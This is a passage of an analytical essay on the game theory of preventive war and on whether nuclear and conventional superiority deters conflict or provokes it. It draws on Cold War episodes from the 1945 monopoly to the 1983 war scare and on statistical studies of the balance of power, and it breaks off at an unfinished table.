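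A stronger state that expects to decline often has more reason to strike early than a weaker one. Suppose a leading state expects its share of power to fall from 80 percent to 50. War now would give it 70 per period, later peace would give it at most 60, and war is the better choice if it looks more than three periods ahead. A weak state that expects to fall from 30 percent to nothing would get 20 per period from war and at most 10 from later peace, and it has to look more than eight periods ahead before war is the better choice. Both states expect to lose 30 points, but the leader has more to protect and a better chance of winning.

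Some statistical evidence supports the general argument. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) measured how strong states could expect each other to become, because earlier tests had mostly used their current power. When one state's expected future chance of winning a war against another rose, the other became more likely to start one. Most pairs of states include no nuclear power, so this is mainly evidence about conventional war.

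### Why the rising side cannot promise restraint

War in these examples wastes 20 units in every period, so both sides should be able to do better by avoiding it. The rising side could promise its rival 45 units per period forever and keep 55, which would give each side more than the 40 it expects from fighting now. But once the rising side has 80 percent of the power, it can get 70 by fighting, so it has no reason to keep accepting 55. Its rival can foresee this and will not believe the promise.

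The political scientist James Fearon made this commitment problem central to the study of war in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). No court can hold a powerful state to its word. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the blog *Political Violence at a Glance*, adds that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. Even a sincere promise does not solve the problem, because a different government may be in power by then.

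Better information would have prevented the wars in Powell's 1996 model, but it does not solve a commitment problem. In Powell's example, British leaders became more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939, after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, which made them more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

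Powell found the same problem behind preemptive attacks. If whoever strikes first has a 65 percent chance of winning, each side expects 65 − 10 = 55 units from striking first, so together they want 110 when there are only 100. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which almost immediately shifts the balance of power toward the rival. In Schelling's game of surprise attack, both sides prefer peace if they can trust each other, but here no settlement can give both sides as much as they expect from striking first.

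A concession can also shift the balance, as when a state gives up high ground such as the Golan Heights. Fearon showed that such a state need not fight at once, even though each concession leads to another. If every small concession changes the balance only slightly, the stronger side can keep taking concessions that are each too small to fight over. War becomes likely when one concession changes the balance suddenly. In Powell's version, the balance has to shift by about 25 percentage points if a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. If a state met a demand to give up the weapons that protect it, the balance could easily shift that much.

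Powell's last reason for war requires no shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a war that removes the rival might be cheaper in the long run. If each side must spend 12 units per period on arms and a war would permanently destroy 20 in total, at least one of them would do better to attack. Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States would have to be ready to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than the Soviets could inflict in return. If the cost of keeping that position went on indefinitely, he thought, it might force Americans to consider whether they had a duty "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". He was describing the cost of staying ahead, and a force that only has to survive and retaliate may be cheaper to maintain, particularly if the rival is trying to catch up.

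### Arming in secret

In the standard model of preventive war, power shifts happen by themselves, as when one economy grows faster than another. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls economic shifts that are large and fast enough to matter "exceedingly rare". Most big shifts come from military investments that governments choose to make. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) examines what difference this choice makes.

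If a state can see its rival's investment in weapons completely, peace holds, however large the resulting shift in power would be. The state can threaten a preventive war before the weapons are finished. The rival foresees that it would pay for the weapons and be attacked before it had them, so it does not start the programme.

A hidden programme is different, because the rival might finish it before anyone notices. Debs and Monteiro's 2013 appendix to *Known Unknowns* gives the exact condition for peace. If *s* is the chance of detecting the programme, the rival is deterred when

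(1 − *s*) × gain from arming ≤ cost of arming

Suppose arming costs the rival 6 and would gain it 30. With an 80 percent chance of detection, the expected gain from arming secretly is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which only equals the cost, so the rival has no reason to try it.

With a lower chance of detection, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the rival never armed, the other state would stop attacking without evidence, and the rival could then arm safely. If the rival always armed, the other state would always attack, and the rival would have wasted its money. Each has to keep the other guessing, so some attacks hit a state that is not arming. When a preventive war costs 20, the formulas give these results:

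| Chance of detection | Chance that the rival arms | Chance of preventive war | Share of wars against a rival that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 80% | 76% | 16% |
| 70% | 87% | 74% | 6% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 0% | None |

The chances of war are high here because the made-up numbers give both sides strong motives, so the pattern matters more than the figures. Better intelligence reduces the number of mistaken wars fairly quickly, but it hardly reduces the overall chance of war until it is good enough to deter arming, at which point the danger of war disappears.

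Military superiority lowers the cost of preventive war. If that cost falls from 20 to 10 and the chance of detection is 50 percent, the chance of war falls slightly, from 76 to 70 percent, but the share of wars against a rival that is not arming rises from 16 to 43 percent. This is because the rival has more to fear and arms less often, while the stronger state attacks without evidence just as often as before. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more often states will launch them against rivals that are not arming.

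### Iraq in 2003

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) applies the theory to the American invasion. The United States believed that a nuclear-armed Iraq would be safe from any attempt to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Because it had won easily in 1991, it expected a war against a non-nuclear Iraq to be fairly easy too. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made American leaders fear that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists, which made an Iraqi bomb seem much worse. The attacks also made them lose confidence that their intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time.

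The United States demanded conclusive evidence that Iraq had disarmed. In September 2002 Saddam agreed to let UN inspectors return after nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous. He would not acknowledge that his nuclear programme no longer existed, possibly because he wanted Iran and Israel to remain unsure. After the invasion it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programmes to build them.

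North Korea had a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States did not invade. Debs and Monteiro attribute this to the damage North Korea could do with conventional weapons, which made a preventive war look far more destructive. Getting the bomb would also change less, since the United States already had few good military options against North Korea.

David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks both governments deceived themselves. He argues that the United States ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes and did not look hard for information about what the war would cost, while Saddam misjudged American resolve. Debs and Monteiro reply that suspicion was reasonable given what Western governments knew at the time. They concede that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. That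 is a large concession, because the model's predictions depend on the expected effect of the bomb and the expected cost of the war. The theory explains well why a lack of evidence did not protect Iraq, but it is compatible with Lake's view that the American estimates were foolish.

Iraq is also a case of the stronger side striking early to keep its advantage. American leaders expected their superiority to make the war easy, but they still did not feel safe enough to wait.

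*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the commitment problem to a state that is close to building AI far more capable than people. Once the state has built it, its rivals might have to rely on its goodwill from then on. They can see its data centres by satellite but not the software running there, so its progress is partly hidden. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expresses doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify a war. But the 2003 invasion of Iraq was justified with faulty intelligence, so it is hard to be confident that governments would wait for reliable intelligence.

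### When a state can do something else

A state has little reason to start a preventive war if the effects will not last. In an extended version of their model, Debs and Monteiro let the defeated rival restart its weapons programme after some time. A patient attacker then weighs its losses from the war against the number of periods of safety it gains. If the war causes losses of 60 and keeps the rival from arming for three periods, the attacker loses 20 per period of safety. If the effect lasts for twelve periods, it loses only 5. It should attack only if the rival's new weapons would do it more harm than that in each period. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro opposed a strike on Iran partly for this reason. Important sites were deep underground or near cities, and Debs and Monteiro expected the programme to continue after a strike, perhaps faster. Bombing may work even less well against a lead that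 depends on knowledge, since surviving engineers can rebuild what was destroyed.

A declining state might also try to find out whether the rising state is hostile. Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline* describes the usual pessimistic view that a hostile state has every reason to act friendly until it is strong enough to stop pretending, so a rising state's cooperation reveals very little about its intentions.

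But this depends on how the declining state behaves. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, finds that the declining state can learn more about the rising state's aims if it hedges, partly containing the rising state without going to war. A hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly if its rival will partly contain it anyway, so it is more likely to show its aims early. Suppose half of all rising states are hostile. If 90 percent of the hostile ones pretend to be friendly, a state that cooperates still has a 47 percent chance of being hostile. If hedging reduces the share that pretends to 20 percent, that chance falls to 17 percent.

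Yoder concludes that hedging can avert preventive war even when the shift in power is large, if the two states' goals are actually compatible. If the declining state knows they are incompatible, the commitment problem remains. Hedging also takes time, because the declining state has to observe its rival's behavior while the rival still has something to gain by revealing its aims. A sudden breakthrough might not leave enough time for this.

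The rising side can reduce the risk of an early strike by limiting its advantage. In the earlier example, it cannot credibly promise to leave its rival 45 units after a shift to 80–20. If it shares some of its technology, or visibly gives up part of it, and the balance moves only to 70–30, the shift no longer exceeds the surplus. A peaceful bargain then becomes possible, although a side that demands too much could still prevent it.

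### What nuclear weapons change

In most of these examples, each side loses only 10 units by fighting, but it would lose far more to nuclear retaliation. If each side would lose 50, avoiding war saves them 100 in total, and no shift in power can be larger than that. For one of two equal states, a war now is worth 50 − 50 = 0, so it loses nothing by accepting even a very poor settlement later. A change in the balance should therefore not lead to a preventive war as long as both sides keep a second-strike capability. A leading state that wants to stop a nuclear-armed rival from catching up has the same problem, because a few surviving warheads could make its attack a disaster.

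The hard case is an edge that would eventually let the rising side disarm its rival. Attacking now would still ruin the declining side if the rising side's weapons could survive the attack. But the declining side may think that living at its rival's mercy would be almost as bad. Its expected loss from waiting (N) is then nearly as large as its loss from striking first (F), so the threshold from the case for mutual vulnerability, (F − N)/(S − N), is close to zero. A slight fear of attack could then be enough to make it strike, though it might try to sabotage the new technology first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that the mere expectation of an overwhelming and lasting lead from AI can drive a dangerous race.

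The case for superiority is therefore strongest when the lead is long-standing, the two sides already divide benefits in line with it, and the rival could catch up only by arming openly. Mutual vulnerability has its strongest case when power is shifting quickly or secretly but both sides can still retaliate. A fast, hidden technology that threatened a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate would meet neither set of conditions.

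## What American nuclear advantage did from 1945 to 1983

The United States led the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons for about twenty years after 1945, and for much of that time it expected to lose its lead. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that the United States was about to regain the lead. In models of preventive war, such expected shifts in power are dangerous, but neither side attacked the other. Supporters of superiority think the American lead restrained the Soviet Union, while supporters of mutual vulnerability think it provoked crises that fear of nuclear war then ended.

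Warhead totals show roughly how the balance moved. Paul Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* (2019) gives the figures up to 1948, and David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* gives those for 1950 and 1962. The figures for 1983 are common outside estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
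| 1950 | 369 | A handful |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1962 | Over 27,000 | About 3,300 |
| 1983 | About 23,000 | About 36,000 |

### The monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years only the United States had the bomb, but it could not have dropped many bombs quickly. Until mid-1948 it had about 30 to 35 aircraft that could carry one. A team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare only two a day, so the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. Secrecy made planning harder. According to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), the planners of a proposed bombing campaign called Broiler assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, about twice as many as existed.

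The Soviet Union could not reach American cities, but it had about 175 divisions against the roughly ten that the Western powers could muster to defend Western Europe. American officials thought the Soviet army could overrun the continent in about six months. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not defeat the country. The nuclear monopoly therefore gave the United States a large advantage in its ability to punish the Soviet Union, but not a decisive edge.

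Stalin said in public that atomic bombs could only frighten people with weak nerves. In private he told his scientists that Hiroshima had broken the balance of power, and in 1950 he worried that even a few bombs could destroy Moscow. Avey finds that Stalin did not expect a sudden American attack but expected the United States to use the bomb in any war that started for another reason. He was careful to avoid such a war, dropping his request for an occupation zone in Japan when President Truman refused it and withdrawing his troops from Iran in 1946 after the Iranians took their case to the United Nations.

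Stalin took a bigger risk over Germany. In June 1948 the Western powers agreed to set up a West German state and announced a new currency for their zones. On 24 June the Soviet Union cut the last land and water routes from those zones to West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, said that if the Soviet Union lost in Germany, it would have lost the Second World War.

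The Soviet Union could have made the Berlin blockade much tighter. It did not jam the radars that guided the Western airlift, and its officers kept helping Western officials manage the air routes. Food and coal still reached the western sectors from the Soviet zone. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having prevented the creation of West Germany.

Avey concludes that fear of the bomb helped keep the blockade limited, but he admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the risk of a nuclear attack when making decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other reasons for caution. His country had lost more than 20 million people in the war, and the American economy was almost three times as large as the Soviet one. In July 1948 the United States sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, its only nuclear signal of the crisis, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.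 Stalin probably knew this, and he did not change course, so the episode doesn't help separate the effect of the bomb from his other reasons for caution.

Superiority theory correctly predicts that the weaker side would avoid war and eventually give way, but it explains less well why Stalin challenged the only nuclear power when his own bomb was perhaps a year or two away. He seems to have cared too much about Germany to wait, which fits Jervis's view that the stakes matter more than the military balance. Holloway adds that the American monopoly made Stalin more restrained in using force but less willing to compromise, because he feared concessions would invite more pressure.

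### The argument for preventive war

Some people thought it foolish to let the Soviet Union get the bomb at all. *Historical Trends on Preemption* lists the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who voiced the logic of attacking while only the United States had it.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that preventive war also had support inside the American government. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini urged the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that the armed forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Truman should consider the change, and bracketed the passages for him. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, went further, arguing that an enemy committed an act of war merely by building a force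 intended to destroy the United States. In 1950 the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post after he recommended preventive war in an interview. Shortly before, the secretary of the navy had spoken publicly of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

Gentile calls all of this preventive war, but the proposals differed. The Bikini board mainly feared a surprise attack, and much of what it wanted was closer to preemption. Only Anderson's proposal, to attack a rival for arming, follows the logic of Powell's model.

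Truman rejected preventive war, and later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile attributes the decision to uncertainty about what would justify an attack and to the American ideal of not attacking first. The war plans suggest a more practical reason, which is that a preventive war would have sacrificed the countries the United States most wanted to protect. Under the plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, bombing would not stop the Soviet army. The allies would lose Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had in 1944. The United States could not have timed an attack well either, because the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, several years before the CIA had thought probable.

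### The closing window, 1949 to 1954

The Soviet test ended the monopoly but left the United States far ahead. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949. But American officials worried about where the balance was heading. As Holloway recounts, NSC-68 warned in April 1950 that a Soviet surprise nuclear attack would become possible within four or five years.

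The historian Marc Trachtenberg called the American lead of these years a "wasting asset". Officials knew it would shrink, so they felt pressure to gain something from it while it lasted. *Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg, 1999) draws on that work to dispute the common view that NSC-68 was a defensive document. NSC-68 ruled out preventive war but called for "calculated and gradual coercion" to make Soviet power retreat. The aim was a lead so large that the United States could do this without firing a shot. NSC-68 also described containment, the existing policy, as "no more than a policy of bluff" without superior strength (Dickinson College, *NSC-68 (1950)*). In the terms used here, superiority was meant for compellence as well as deterrence.

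The United States never carried out this policy, and Trachtenberg attributes this partly to timing. Rearmament took about two years to transform the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Eisenhower cut military spending, and John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, opposed an aggressive policy. By the end of 1954 the government had settled for defending what it had. Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC-68, had already complained that the country was turning into "a sort of hedge-hog", unattractive to attack but not very worrying to anyone at a distance.

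The American nuclear lead achieved little in Korea. When the war began in June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and China had none, yet China entered the war that autumn. Chinese leaders who opposed entering feared that the Americans would use the bomb. Those in favour replied that China's alliance with the Soviet Union, which had only a few bombs, would deter the Americans. American planners repeatedly studied using nuclear weapons but found few good targets in Korea. Attacking bases or cities in China would have widened the war, and America's allies strongly objected. China's entry is hard for superiority theory to explain, although China had a great deal at stake once American troops were advancing towards its border.

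In 1953 Eisenhower's government hinted that it might use nuclear weapons to end the Korean War, and he later claimed that this threat had produced the armistice. Holloway, drawing on newer Russian evidence, finds that Stalin's death in March was the key event. Eisenhower nevertheless concluded that nuclear threats worked, and relied on them in later crises.

Pressure to use the lead continued into 1954. That February General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, said the United States could now aim "to disarm an enemy rather than to destroy him", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Eisenhower had wondered in 1953 whether the cost of staying ahead might one day justify starting a war. But in 1954 he told reporters that there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else" against preventive war. That June he asked senior officers what they would do with a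 victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins.

Scholars disagree about how strong the temptation was. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), Richard Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that his research changed his mind about how common preventive-war thinking was. But Betts finds him a little too sympathetic to that thinking and says he makes too little of the difference between preventive and preemptive attack. The evidence shows that senior officials felt the pressure Powell's model describes, but not that either president came close to ordering an attack.

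The hydrogen bomb made such an attack even less attractive. In March 1954 Churchill wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the new weapons would obliterate several million people in London. After the Geneva summit of 1955, Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister each believed that the other side also regarded nuclear war as unacceptable. Holloway thinks this shared understanding restrained them even though their forces gave both sides a reason to strike first. So the leaders behaved as if they were mutually vulnerable about a decade before the Soviet Union had a secure second-strike force.

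### Superiority made public, 1961 to 1962

In 1962 the United States had 203 intercontinental missiles and 144 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union had 36 and 72, and far fewer bombers that could reach the other side. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Kennedy administration studied a limited first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. But neither government believed it could strike first without suffering retaliation, so the American advantage could at most have limited the damage the United States suffered in a war.

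Khrushchev knew how weak his forces were. In 1960 he told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that completely destroying the United States would take 300 intercontinental missiles, at a time when he had about a dozen. Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, show from Soviet archives that he still considered this force sufficient because he believed even one nuclear explosion in an American city would be more than Eisenhower would accept. In December 1959 he proposed cutting the Soviet armed forces by at least a million men and relying on nuclear deterrence. His reasoning closely resembles Preble and Ruiz's argument for sufficiency.

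Khrushchev also hoped to win concessions by exaggerating his strength. In 1958 and again in 1961 he set deadlines for the Western powers to give up their position in West Berlin, and he let both pass. He estimated the chance that these demands would lead to war at about 5 percent. By the formula for a contest in risk-taking, that risk makes sense only if the gain from success is at least one nineteenth as large as the loss from a nuclear war. Khrushchev compared the Western presence in Berlin to an officer breaking wind at a ball, and said that this was no reason to shoot oneself. In August 1961 he settled for building the Berlin Wall.

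The United States exposed the bluff two months later. Satellite photographs had shown that any missile gap was in America's favour. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by attacking first. In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba.

Historians have proposed several motives for the Cuban deployment. Holloway thinks the most important was to improve the Soviet strategic position, because Khrushchev sent far more than the defence of Cuba required. The plan included 50,000 troops, a submarine base and 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. The launchers would have more than doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to hit the United States.

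Other historians, many of them Russian, argue that Khrushchev sent the missiles mainly to save Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. He had good reason to expect one because the United States had backed a failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Craig and Radchenko object that during the crisis he forbade his commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission, which they say largely defeated the purpose of defending the island at all costs. This objection is weak, because he could have hoped the missiles would deter an invasion without being willing to fire them.

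Craig and Radchenko stress prestige as Khrushchev's motive. He resented American bases around the Soviet Union and wanted to give the Americans "a little of their own medicine". He had compared those bases to a possible Soviet base in Cuba as early as April 1961, so Gilpatric's speech cannot have given him the idea, though it may have made him more willing to act on it. Berlin is less convincing as a main motive. Holloway thinks Khrushchev wanted to put more pressure on the United States after his failures there, but in January 1962 Khrushchev had told his colleagues that he was content with the situation in the city.

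These motives are compatible. Khrushchev probably thought his arsenal was large enough to deter an attack on the Soviet Union but too small to protect a distant ally or make the United States treat him as an equal. This would explain why he took such a risk to move missiles closer after saying that more hydrogen bombs would make no difference. If so, American superiority helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, because it led Khrushchev to look for a quick way to offset his disadvantage.

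Supporters of superiority can reply that Khrushchev removed the missiles from Cuba, but American officials disagreed about why. According to *Preponderance Lost*, McNamara thought both sides had stepped back because they feared nuclear war, while Nitze gave more weight to American superiority. Craig and Radchenko agree with McNamara, and define the nuclear revolution as leaders' determination to avoid nuclear war once it looks possible. When Castro suggested a first strike if the Americans invaded, Khrushchev was appalled and said that no first strike could knock out the opponent. Their account explains his alarm well, but it can't predict which side will concede more, and every crisis that ends without a nuclear war seems to confirm it.

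### The war scare, 1979 to 1983

By 1979 the Soviet Union had more warheads than the United States and could certainly retaliate. The danger now came from an edge that Soviet leaders expected the United States to gain. That December, NATO decided to answer new Soviet SS-20 missiles by putting 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983. The Pershing II was very accurate and could reach the western Soviet Union in minutes. Soviet planners feared it could destroy their command centres before anyone ordered retaliation. American officials said it could not reach Moscow, but the Soviets did not believe them.

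The 108 missiles carried one warhead each, too few to destroy the Soviet Union's more than one thousand missile silos. They looked more threatening alongside missile defences. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and said he hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. He had some reason to worry, because partial defences can make striking first more tempting, as Kent and Thaler later calculated. But in 1983 SDI was a research plan, and no one knew whether it would work.

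Andropov had been looking for signs of an American attack since 1981, when he ran the KGB and started a programme called RYaN (from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack") with military intelligence. Moscow asked its officers abroad to watch for evidence of preparations, such as lights burning late in government ministries or unusual efforts to collect blood. The programme risked making Moscow more frightened than its own officers were. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe the reports themselves.

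Two incidents in September 1983 raised the tension. Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons.

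American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence in a secret report, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, and found that judgment much too confident. The board noted that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert during the exercise, and Soviet forces had suspended flights, apparently to keep more aircraft ready for combat. It thought the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The report became public in 2015.

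The historian Simon Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on archives from the former Soviet bloc. He argues that RYaN was still in its early stages in 1983 and could not have done what later accounts claim. Soviet-bloc intelligence services had watched NATO's exercises for years and understood that Able Archer was one of them. He finds no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week.

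Miles's case against the claim that the world came close to nuclear war is stronger than the case for it. The alerts do not show that anyone in Moscow was preparing to strike, because a cautious commander might order them even if he thought an attack very unlikely. The board's narrower criticism, that American analysts had been too quick to dismiss Soviet fear as propaganda, is still sound, because Soviet leaders had spent two years building a system to detect a first strike. Many Soviet military records remain closed, so a stronger conclusion either way would be premature.

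Reagan did not want the war that Soviet intelligence was watching for through RYaN. Craig and Radchenko quote him calling people at the Pentagon who thought a nuclear war was winnable "crazy". But Soviet leaders could see American weapons more easily than his intentions, and they had reason to be suspicious. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) describes American nuclear policy throughout the Cold War as "a continuous search for superiority".

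The theory of mutual vulnerability explains this episode fairly well. Soviet leaders feared an edge that the United States did not yet have, and they could wait because they could still retaliate. Supporters of superiority take the Soviet Union's agreement in 1987 to scrap its SS-20s as proof that the American build-up had worked. But the United States gave up its Pershing IIs in the same treaty, and by then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to end the arms race.

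### What the four episodes have in common

The United States never attacked to preserve its lead, and the Soviet Union never attacked to end its inferiority. But the Soviet Union and its allies still challenged the United States when it was far ahead, in the blockade of Berlin, the Korean War, the later Berlin crises and the placement of missiles in Cuba. Craig and Radchenko argue that neither superpower risked a direct confrontation after 1962, although the alert of 1973 is at least a partial exception.

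This timing fits poorly with superiority theory, which implies that such challenges should have become more common as the American lead shrank. Its supporters can answer that the Berlin Wall had removed the main cause of conflict, and that the Soviet Union did grow bolder in the 1970s in places such as Angola and Afghanistan. The Cuban missile crisis may also have frightened both sides into being more careful, regardless of the nuclear balance.

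Superiority theory looks better when judged by how the confrontations ended. The United States kept its position in Berlin each time, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. But in Berlin the United States was also defending what it already had, so Jervis's theory predicts the same result. A better test would be a case where the United States used a large nuclear lead to change the status quo. The closest case was its advance into North Korea in the autumn of 1950, which China drove back.

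The evidence is also limited because the four episodes involve the same two main rivals, and most of the leaders had lived through the Second World War, which may have made them unusually afraid of another. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues more generally that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain American choices about nuclear weapons.

The United States also never had a decisive edge in these years. During the monopoly, the Soviet army could have seized Western Europe, and from the mid-1950s American leaders had to expect that some Soviet bombs would reach their targets. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do if it could disarm its rival with losses it was willing to accept.

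## When conventional superiority deterred and when it provoked

Conventional wars show the effects of a decisive edge better than the Cold War does, because states without nuclear weapons have often faced a rival that could defeat them with losses it would accept. Scholars also have many more conventional cases to count.

### Quick victories and long wars

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, wrote one of the first books on how states deter each other without nuclear weapons. In *Conventional Deterrence*, an interview about that book, Mearsheimer (2018) explains that he wanted to know when a state facing another large army decides to attack. He thought the attacker's plan mattered more than the number of troops on each side.

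acTVism's *Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026) describes three strategies open to an attacker. It can try to win a quick and decisive victory through a blitzkrieg, wear the enemy down over a long war of attrition, or use a limited-aims strategy, seizing a piece of territory and then defending it. Mearsheimer claims that deterrence fails if leaders believe a blitzkrieg will succeed and usually holds if they expect attrition.

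Over the winter of 1939–40, Germany's plan for attacking France changed much more than the balance of forces did. Hitler wanted to attack soon after Poland fell in September 1939, but his generals resisted because they doubted they could win. In early 1940 they adopted a new plan to send their tanks through the Ardennes forest and cut off the Allied armies. They attacked in May, and France surrendered in six weeks.

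*Conventional Deterrence Redux* (Mueller 2018) treats the prospect of a quick victory with fairly low losses as almost necessary for starting a war, but not sufficient, since many states could easily beat a neighbour and never try. A defender who can make any war long and inflict heavy losses should therefore be fairly safe, even if it would eventually lose. Switzerland and Yugoslavia relied on this during the Cold War. They could not expect to defeat a superpower, but they could threaten an occupier with heavy losses, a form of deterrence by punishment that does not involve bombing cities.

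A defender with distant allies must rely mainly on denial. Gerson argues that the United States must be able to stop an opponent from winning before American forces arrive. This is harder than having the stronger military overall, since most of that military may be an ocean away from the fighting.

The theory's weak point is that it depends on what leaders believe, and leaders who badly want a war tend to persuade themselves that it will be short. Their confidence may then result from the decision to fight. Mueller partly accepts this, saying that a defender should aim to leave no "enthusiastic enemy general or admiral" with a convincing story about an easy win.

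In this theory, superiority protects a defender if it rules out a quick defeat, but it makes an attacker more dangerous. Mearsheimer thinks a state is especially hard to deter when it wants to change the status quo and has far stronger forces, and gives Germany's invasion of Poland as an example. Kroenig similarly thinks an edge is safe if the right state holds it, but Mearsheimer expects any dissatisfied state to look for ways to use force.

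### Why a weaker state attacks

A state decides whether to attack by comparing war with peace, so it may choose a war it will probably lose. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of winning something worth 100, and would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 20 − 10 = 10. If peace is worth 40, the state is deterred. If sanctions or a rival's growth reduce the value of peace to 5, it attacks, though its chance of winning is still 20 percent. Mueller adds that a threat meant to deter can lower the value of peace by making its target feel less secure.

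In *Asymmetric Conflicts*, the political scientist T.V. Paul studied six wars in which the weaker side attacked. Malin lists them in a review: Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, Pakistan's attack in Kashmir in 1965, Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982. Paul rated the importance of several factors in each case from 0 to 10 and found that a major factor was the attacker's plan for a limited gain, which it hoped to secure before the stronger side could react.

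Overall strength may not deter such a plan because the defender has to be willing to use that strength. A defender may let an attacker keep a seized island if the losses from retaking it would outweigh the island's value. Argentina's rulers expected Britain to accept the loss of the Falklands for this reason, but Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands in ten weeks. Mearsheimer calls limited-aims strategies unattractive because limited wars usually grow, but he thinks leaders under enough political pressure will try one anyway.

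### Parity, preponderance and war

Statistical studies disagree about how the balance of power affects the likelihood of war. Powell lists the main ones up to the mid-1990s. Siverson and Tennefoss found that war was less likely between equals, while Kim and Moul each found it less likely when one side was much stronger. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equality was safer in the nineteenth century and preponderance in the twentieth. Mansfield found that both extremes were safer than the middle, and others found no relation. Powell argues that the results conflict because war depends on whether a state's benefits match its power, which these studies did not measure.

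Power-transition theory, which Organski developed with Jacek Kugler, holds that a dominant state shapes the international order to suit itself, and that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied rival catches up. Its supporters therefore recommend that the dominant state stay ahead and also make concessions to rising powers so that they have less to resent, though advocates of superiority usually quote only the first recommendation.

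*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on conflict data, shows how easily the results can reverse with the choice of analysis. It covers pairs of states from 1816 to 2014 and measures power by an index of military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. In one analysis, the stronger state in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation, which supports the idea that a balance of power keeps the peace. In the other, unequal pairs have fewer confrontations, which supports power-transition theory. The chapter does not explain the contradiction.

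The two results can both be true. Here is an invented example, with the number of confrontations per 1,000 years:

| Pair of states | Started by the stronger side | Started by the weaker side | Total |
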